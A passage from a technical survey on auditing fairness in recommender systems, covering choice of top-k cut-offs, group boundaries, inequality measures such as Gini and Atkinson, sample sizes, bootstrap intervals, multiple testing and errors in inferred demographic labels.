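In this example, the two groups have equal exposure over the full ranking (K = 8), but one has the whole advantage at K = 1 and the other is ahead at K = 5. Other examples may not end in equality, because at full length the measure becomes the ordinary exposure disparity, which can be any size. A gap in hit rate, by contrast, always closes at full length.

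Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the measure at K = 50, 100 and 200 on film data, comparing horror films with others, documentaries with others, and films from before 1990 with later ones. At the same level of disparity, models they trained to reduce top-K disparity were more accurate than earlier methods. This is good evidence for training on the top of the list, but it is less informative about what people see, because even 50 items are more than most screens show.

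Some fairness scores depend on k in ways that have little to do with fairness. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, examine eight measures of how evenly a site recommends individual items, which researchers typically calculate at one fixed cut-off. One of them, the fraction of satisfied items, first works out how many places each item would get if the site shared them equally:

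equal share = (k × number of users) / number of items, rounded down

The equal share is the total number of places in all users' lists divided by the number of items, rounded down. The score is the proportion of items that appear in at least that many lists. Consider a site with 100 users and 2,000 items that shows everyone the same list. At k = 19 there are 1,900 places, so the equal share rounds down to zero, every item meets it, and the score is 1. At k = 20 there are 2,000 places and the equal share is one. Only the 20 items in the list meet it, so adding one item to the list lowers the score from 1 to 0.01.

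Another of the eight measures is the proportion of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's top k. It never falls as k grows, so longer lists automatically look fairer by this measure. On the same site, it could not exceed 0.05 at k = 1 or 0.5 at k = 10, however evenly the site spread its recommendations.

Rampisela later identified the reverse fault in a measure that also takes relevance into account. The measure ignores the cut-off by construction, so an auditor could report it "at 10" even though the top ten items have no special influence on the score. Rampisela calls this top-k-insensitivity. A measure can be made to respond to k in more than one way, and the choice can change the result. In tests with k from 1 to 20, two corrected versions of one measure gave conflicting results on whether the top 20 was fairer than the top 1.

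*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of cut-offs, from 10 to 1,000. Link prediction ranks pairs of network members, such as people, by how likely they are to be connected. The groups here are types of pair, such as two women, two men, or a woman and a man, and the target is each type's share of the existing connections. The researchers took a published method that reorders the ranking to match this target and re-ran it on six networks. They scored it with NDKL, which averages the imbalance over every prefix of the list, and with a second measure that compares each type's total exposure with its target.

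Both measures fell quickly at small cut-offs and then settled near zero on all six networks. Oldenburg and colleagues attribute the fall to the greater weight of each prediction in a short list. A calculation supports this. The alternating list of women and men that scored 0.16 at k = 10 would score about 0.006 if it continued alternating to k = 1,000, because the unavoidable imbalance of the first few places would carry less weight.

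The method had already balanced these lists, so their results are of little use for judging how the top of an ordinary ranking compares with the rest. The results do show that a near-zero NDKL is easy to achieve at k = 1,000, the cut-off for the study's main results. Ranking accuracy was mostly stable across cut-offs but varied more on the smallest network, which has 403 basketball players. Oldenburg and colleagues advise checking several cut-offs on small networks.

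### Choosing cut-offs and reporting the curve

Cut-offs are easiest to defend when they match the number of items the interface shows. If a job site sends alerts with three vacancies, shows eight on a laptop screen and puts 25 on a page, then 3, 8 and 25 are natural choices. Researchers can check scroll logs to see whether anyone reaches the twenty-fifth vacancy. A round number such as 10 makes comparison with other studies easier, but it may not match what users of a particular site see.

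People in different groups may also see lists of different lengths. Suppose that in the ten-user example group A mostly uses phones that show three items, and group B uses laptops that show eight. Both groups would have a hit rate of 0.4. If the devices were swapped, group A would still have 0.4 and group B would have 0. Comparing groups at the same k tests the ranking. To test the service people actually get, an evaluation can use each group's own viewing depth, although poor recommendations can themselves make people stop early.

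An auditor should choose the cut-offs before looking at the results. In the ten-user data, group B is worse off at k = 5 and better off at k = 10, and there is no gap at k = 8, so someone who chose k afterwards could support any of these conclusions with a correct figure. Naming one main cut-off in advance prevents this and limits the false alarms that come from testing many cut-offs at once.

The auditor can still publish both groups' hit rates at every k up to the greatest depth that users commonly reach. This needs no further testing when the test ranks the full catalogue, because the hit rate at any k can be calculated from the held-out items' ranks. Readers interested in a screen that shows a different number of items can then compare the groups at that k.

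The alternative is to combine the ranks into one weighted score, such as NDCG. A single score is easier to track over time, and it avoids treating tenth place as a success and eleventh as a complete failure. For users with one held-out item, it is also closely related to the curve, because NDCG@10 is a weighted average of the first ten hit rates:

| Hit rate at k = | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
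|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in NDCG@10 | 37% | 13% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 29% |

If 37% of users looked only at the first item, 13% stopped after the second, and so on, with 29% reading all ten, then NDCG@10 would be the proportion of users who saw their item, assuming that how far people read is unrelated to where the item is ranked. A site can compare these percentages with its logs and, if they differ, replace the standard weights with the observed ones.

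The choice of weights can change which group scores higher when the curves cross. Suppose that everyone in the ten-user example reads either five items or ten. Group A sees its items 40% of the time in both cases, while group B sees its items 10% of the time when reading five and 60% when reading ten. Group B then scores higher if more than 60% of people read all ten. If one group's curve is higher at every cut-off, that group scores higher under any weights that give more credit to higher places, so the auditor can rely on a single score for the direction of the gap.

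*Multi-FR* (2021), a method for training fairer recommenders, compares user groups on NDCG at every cut-off from 1 to K, on the grounds that equality over the whole list is not enough. An auditor who summarises a curve in this way should average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs. Over the first 15 cut-offs of the ten-user example, the signed gaps in hit rate average only 0.02, because group A's early lead offsets group B's later one. The average size of the gap is 0.22.

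Recalculating a weighted score with other weights is also useful. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), an audit of language models as recommenders, measured how much two top-ten lists differ with a score that gives more weight to the top places. It repeated the analysis with a steeper and a flatter set of weights. Under all three sets, it found a mismatch between bias inside the models and bias in their lists, which was its main finding. If a gap changes direction under such a check, the auditor should publish the curve and state the cut-off at which the gap reverses.

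## How groups are drawn and how sure the numbers are

After choosing the measure and the cut-offs, an auditor still has to decide who belongs to which group. This decision can create, hide or reverse a gap. Even with sensible groups, a gap may be due to chance, and many published test sets are too small to rule that out.

### Choosing attributes and boundaries

The auditor first picks an attribute. The size of a gap can depend heavily on this, as it did when Li and colleagues measured shoppers' activity by purchases and then by prices paid. Attributes such as age also need boundaries. Suppose a site has equal numbers of users in four age bands:

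| Age | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The older group's hit rate is 0.07 higher than the younger group's if the auditor splits users at age 25, and 0.07 lower if the split is at 50. A split at 35 shows no gap. Plotting the hit rate against exact age would show the pattern, which no single split can.

Broad categories can also hide problems that affect only some of the people in a group. *Stairway to Fairness*, a study of language models as recommenders, uses the age bands 18–24, 25–49, and 50 and over. It sorts film viewers' occupations into "working" and "non-working", which puts students, homemakers, retired people and unemployed people in one group, and it merges music listeners' countries into continents. Merging makes the groups larger and their averages steadier, but a problem that affects only unemployed people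 could be missed when their results are averaged with those of students.

The study drops anyone under 18 and, like most audits, users who don't state an attribute. Excluding users with no stated attribute is harmless if they resemble the users who remain, but people who leave a profile blank may also use the site less, and light users often get less accurate lists. An auditor can instead report them as a separate group. Their hit rate will show whether the site serves them badly, though not whether women among them fare worse than men.

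### Combining attributes

Separate audits of gender and age can miss gaps between groups defined by both, such as older women and older men. For example, if the four groups are equally large and the hit rate is 0.40 for younger women and older men but 0.30 for younger men and older women, the average is 0.35 for women, men, younger users and older users.

Combining attributes reveals such gaps, but the groups shrink quickly. *Stairway to Fairness* combines three attributes in each of its datasets:

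| Dataset | Test users | Attributes | Combined groups | Smallest group | Median group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 620 | Gender, age, occupation | 12 | 2 | 31 | 279 |
| JobRec (job applications) | 523 | Degree, experience, field of study | 36 | 1 | 7 | 70 |
| LFM-1B (music) | 16,611 | Gender, age, continent | 29 | 1 | 59 | 4,260 |

The smallest MovieLens group consists of two non-working women aged 50 or over. A group of one can only have a hit rate of 0 or 1.

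### Reducing many groups to one number

With 12 or 36 groups, auditors usually want a summary. EvalRS's MRED is one, and Rampisela sets out several others. With x as a group's score and N as the number of groups:

- Range = highest x − lowest x
- Standard deviation = the square root of the average squared distance from the mean
- Worst-off groups = the average score of the lowest-scoring quarter of groups
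- Gini index = the average absolute difference between two groups drawn at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the mean
- Atkinson index = 1 − (average of √x)² / mean of x

The Atkinson index has a setting for how strongly it penalises inequality, which is 0.5 here, following Rampisela. Higher values are better for the measures of the worst-off groups, and lower values are better for the other measures. The next table shows all five measures for two invented recommenders, each with four groups of equal size and an average hit rate of 0.40.

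| | System A | System B | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rates of the four groups | 0.20, 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.52, 0.52 | |
| Range | 0.30 | 0.24 | B |
| Standard deviation | 0.117 | 0.120 | A |
| Worst-off groups | 0.20 | 0.28 | B |
| Gini index | 0.141 | 0.150 | A |
| Atkinson index | 0.027 | 0.023 | B |

System A serves one group far worse than the rest, while System B serves one half of users worse than the other. B does better on the range and the worst-off score, which depend only on the extremes. A does slightly better on the standard deviation and the Gini index, which also count the many moderate differences in B. B does better on the Atkinson index because square roots fall steeply near zero, so one very low score has a large effect. An auditor who cares most about the worst-served users has a reason to prefer B, but the arithmetic does not determine which system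 is fairer.

The Gini and Atkinson indices divide by the mean, so they measure relative gaps between groups, while the range and the standard deviation measure absolute gaps. The two kinds of measure can give different results on whether a less accurate recommender is fairer, just as a ratio and a difference can when there are only two groups.

The highest possible Gini index also depends on the number of groups. For N groups it is 1 − 1/N, which gives 0.5 for two groups and 0.92 for twelve, so a Gini index for gender is not comparable with one for twelve combined groups. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) warn about such unreachable ranges in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*. A score of 0.5 seems middling if the measure runs from 0 to 1, but poor if it can only run from 0.3 to 0.6.

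### Fair between groups, unequal between individuals

*Stairway to Fairness* examines whether a recommender that is fair to groups is also fair to individuals. It tests four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in the second half of 2024: GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model receives a user's recent history and some examples of what the user chose next, and recommends ten items. The researchers ran every model twice, once with the user's attributes in the prompt and once without, for eight runs per dataset. They calculated the same measures between combined groups and between individual users.

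GLM-4-9B was the most accurate model overall on the film and music data. These are its results without attributes in the prompt, with both Gini indices calculated from NDCG@10:

| Dataset | HR@10 | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.377 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| JobRec | 0.054 | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| LFM-1B | 0.658 | 0.162 | 0.462 |

On MovieLens the groups look nearly equal while individuals look very unequal. The Atkinson index shows where the inequality lies, because it splits exactly into two parts:

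1 − individual index = (1 − between-group index) × (1 − within-group index)

Almost all the inequality on MovieLens is between people in the same group. The individual index is 0.636, the between-group index is 0.015, and the within-group index is 0.630.

The study rightly warns that fairness between groups can hide large disparities between users, but its Gini index of 0.705 for MovieLens overstates the problem. A Gini index can't be lower than the share of people who score zero, and 62.3% of MovieLens users had no hit. On JobRec, 94.6% had none, which accounts for nearly all of its Gini index of 0.956. If a recommender gave every user the same 37.7% chance of a hit, about 62% would still miss by luck alone, and the Gini index would be about 0.62. One test on a few held-out items is too noisy to measure how well a site serves one person, whereas a group average is much less affected by luck.

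The study also finds that fairness worsens as auditors combine more attributes. Some of this is unavoidable because a group's average lies between the averages of its subgroups, which means that splitting groups can widen the range of averages but never narrow it. Smaller groups also have noisier averages.

Two other results are easier to accept. No individual measure consistently ranked the eight runs in the same order as any group measure, so one kind can't replace the other. Adding users' attributes to the prompt mostly made little difference. The main exception was Ministral-8B on the music data, where the hit rate fell from 0.451 to 0.317.

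### Taking account of how similar users are

Measures of individual inequality treat any two users alike, even if one has mainstream taste and the other likes music that few people play. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose pairwise user unfairness (PUF), which counts a difference in accuracy more heavily when the two users are alike:

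PUF = the average, over all pairs of users, of (similarity × absolute difference in accuracy)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the overlap between the users' histories. If two users have accuracy scores of 0.5 and 0.1, the pair contributes 0.32 when their similarity is 0.8, but only 0.04 when it is 0.1.

The researchers tested PUF on four datasets of music, videos and films, with seven recommenders and k = 10. In one test, they first gave every user relevant items, then replaced the lists of 10% of users at a time with lists of irrelevant items. Inequality should peak when half the users have bad lists, then fall. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern, but the Gini index kept rising as more users got bad lists. An older measure, which compares the items that similar users receive but ignores relevance, barely changed.

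In another test, they arranged the data so that the most similar users had the smallest differences in accuracy. PUF was close to 0, its fairest value, while the older measure stayed at about 0.8. PUF therefore responds to both of the things it combines. Its ranking of the seven recommenders was closest to the standard deviation's, though the two rankings usually differed.

PUF has weaknesses that matter for an audit. Most users have little in common, so scores are tiny. On the video data, all seven recommenders scored between 0.0000 and 0.0003. PUF also tended to give better scores to less accurate recommenders. On one of the film datasets, the recommender with the lowest hit rate had the best PUF. As with MRED, a site that gave nobody a relevant item would score a perfect 0.

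Another objection to PUF is that it defines similarity by users' histories, which depend partly on what a site has shown them. Rampisela and colleagues argue that dissimilar users can't expect similar treatment, but PUF may discount a gap between equally qualified women and men whose histories differ, so it suits entertainment better than job recommendation.

### How many users an audit needs

Two groups will almost never have exactly the same hit rate in a test, even if the recommender serves them equally well. Auditors usually call a gap significant if one at least as large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the true gap is zero. The power of a test is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a real gap of a given size exists. For two equally large groups with a hit rate near p, 80% power requires:

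users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / gap²

Detecting a gap of 0.02 around a hit rate of 0.30 requires about 8,200 users per group. Halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples that number to about 33,000.

Most test sets are far smaller. The next table gives the smallest gap that each could detect with 80% power if hit rates were near 0.30. The Last.fm row assumes the best case, an even split.

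| Test set | Users in the two groups | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm 1K (Boratto and colleagues) | 134 and 134 | 0.16 |
| JobRec, high school and university | 157 and 254 | 0.13 |
| MovieLens 1M, women and men | 163 and 457 | 0.12 |
| The invented job site with HR@10 of 0.32 and 0.35 | 1,000 and 3,000 | 0.05 |
| LFM-1B, women and men | About 3,700 and 12,900 | 0.02 |

The last three datasets from *Stairway to Fairness* therefore differ greatly in how small a gender or education gap they can detect, and only LFM-1B comes close to detecting a gap of 0.02. JobRec's actual hit rates are around 0.05, and at that level its smallest detectable gap is about 0.06, which is larger than the hit rate itself. Average NDCG varies somewhat less than average hit rate, but a gender gap in NDCG among the 620 MovieLens users would still have to be about 0.08 to be detected.

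A non-significant result from a small test is weak evidence that the groups are served equally well. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" should also report how large a gap the test could have missed.

### Chance makes many groups look unequal

Sampling error does more than blur a summary of many groups. It pushes the summary upwards. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show this for the range, the variance and several related measures. For the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the average effect is exact:

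expected variance between measured scores = true variance + average squared standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a group's measured score and its true score. In one simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 0.80. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling error alone gives their measured accuracies a standard deviation of nearly 0.06. Small groups have large standard errors, so an attribute with many small groups tends to look more unfair than one with a few large groups, even when neither has a real gap.

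Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance between groups corrects for chance variation. For GLM-4-9B on MovieLens, this correction leaves no group differences. Individual NDCG scores there have a standard deviation of 0.330. If scores vary that much within every group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.09 between the twelve group averages, or 0.07 without the group of two. The measured standard deviation between the averages is smaller, at 0.055.

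*Stairway to Fairness* also reports an F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation expected by chance, so values near 1 are unremarkable. By the usual thresholds, which are approximate here, all eight LFM-1B runs show a significant difference between groups, so the groups of music listeners do differ. None of the eight MovieLens runs shows a significant difference, but there is too little data to tell whether the groups of film viewers differ.

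### Bootstrap intervals

A confidence interval gives the range of gaps that are compatible with the data. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one for almost any measure:

1. From the women in the test, draw as many women at random as there are, allowing repeats. Do the same for the men.
2. Calculate the gap between these two resampled groups.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the gaps. The rest span the 95% interval.

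The auditor should draw whole users, with all their held-out items, because one person's interactions tend to resemble each other. On the invented job site, the hit-rate gap of 0.03 has an interval of roughly −0.004 to 0.064, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one twice as large.

The bootstrap fails for very small groups. Resampling a group of one returns the same person every time, so the interval has no width even though the data contain almost no information about the group. The bootstrap can also fail for summaries of many groups, because resampling adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. Intervals corrected for both sources of noise contained it over 99% of the time. On census data with small racial and age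 groups, the ordinary intervals for differences in a model's true positive rate excluded zero, while the corrected ones included it.

Resampling users also leaves out variation from training. In their critique of evaluation by averages, Ekstrand and colleagues compared an older film recommender with a proposed replacement on 1,500 test users. The older one gave women noticeably less accurate lists than men, and the new one closed the gap. When they repeated the experiment 50 times with different data splits and starting values for training, the overall improvement in accuracy was not stable, but the narrowing of the gender gap appeared to be.

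### Several cut-offs, many tests

Results at k = 5 and k = 10 are not independent confirmations of each other, because everyone with a hit in the top five also has one in the top ten. Within a group, the correlation between the two hits is:

correlation = √[HR@5 × (1 − HR@10) / (HR@10 × (1 − HR@5))]

With hit rates of 0.20 at k = 5 and 0.30 at k = 10, the correlation between hits at the two cut-offs is 0.76. If the sample of women produces a false gap at k = 5 by chance, a similar gap will probably appear at k = 10.

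Testing many combinations produces false alarms. An auditor who compares each of 12 groups with everyone else, on three measures at three cut-offs, runs 108 tests. If the recommender serves all groups equally, an average of about five will be significant at the 5% level. Correlation between the tests doesn't change that average, but it makes the false alarms cluster, which can look like a consistent pattern. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that detailed breakdowns can turn into a search for any significant result.

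The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 108 tests, a result is significant only if its probability under chance alone is below 0.05%. Detecting the gap of 0.02 would then take about 19,800 users per group instead of 8,200.

That correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. The auditor can instead shuffle the group labels among users thousands of times and record the most extreme of the 108 test results each time. A result from the original labels counts only if it is more extreme than 95% of those records. Because every shuffle keeps each user's scores together, this method accounts for the correlation between cut-offs. Naming the main comparisons and the main cut-off in advance takes even less work, and the auditor can publish the remaining results as leads to check on new data.

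### Why auditors have to guess

Measuring gaps between groups requires knowing which group each user belongs to, and this information is often unavailable. LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for only about 6% of its American members, who chose to answer a survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). The company tried to correct for this self-selection. The corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but their size was hard to calibrate, and each system tested would have needed its own correction.

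*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) explains why demographic data is scarce. Members may not want to disclose their race, and both good practice and privacy rules encourage companies to hold as little sensitive data as possible. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, add that collecting some attributes is illegal in certain settings. Existing records may also be wrong because people misreported or because a company randomly changed some answers to protect privacy.

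Auditors infer attributes such as race from names, addresses or photographs. American lenders and health insurers use a method called BISG, which estimates race from surname and address. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports that BISG has an AUC above 0.9 for most groups, but 0.77 and 0.61 for the two smallest. AUC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher chance of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

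### What wrong labels do to a gap

Random errors shrink a gap, because each labelled group contains some members of the other:

measured gap = true gap × (share of group A's labels that are right + share of group B's labels that are right − 1)

Suppose the true hit rates are 0.30 for women and 0.40 for men, the groups are equally large, and 15% of each have the wrong label. The measured rates are then 0.315 and 0.385, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. It shrinks much more when one group is a small minority. If one user in ten belongs to the minority and the error rate is still 15%, most of the people with the minority label are from the majority, and the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.037. When a company has changed answers at random at a known rate, an auditor can reverse this calculation, but doing so also magnifies the sampling error.

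Errors in group labels can create a gap where none exists if they depend on how well the site serves people. For example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men might have the same hit rate of 0.34. A tool that guesses gender from names correctly labels 800 of the women, whose hit rate is 0.40, but labels the other 200 as men because their names are rare in the data. Those 200 have a hit rate of only 0.10. The audit would report 0.40 for women and 0.30 for men, because the badly served women would be counted in the men's average.

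Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested five tools that infer demographic labels and found that they tended to label members of minorities as White. One that worked from photographs also tended to label women as men. The researchers then used the inferred labels to re-rank real lists of people with one of LinkedIn's algorithms. In a list of 3,251 chess players, one tool labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. After the re-ranking, the men who were actually Hispanic had a smaller share of the top places than before. An audit that used the same faulty labels could have missed this, because the algorithm had balanced the list by those labels.

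Ghosh and colleagues advise against re-ranking with inferred attributes unless the inferences are extremely accurate. Errors in those inferences are less of a problem when measuring gaps, because an auditor can report the uncertainty instead of acting on a guess about each person. *De-Biasing the Bias* proposes recalculating the gap under a range of assumptions about how accurate the labels are. If the gap favors the same group under every assumption, the audit can report its direction with some confidence. For the smallest groups, the plausible range of errors may be too wide to establish a direction.
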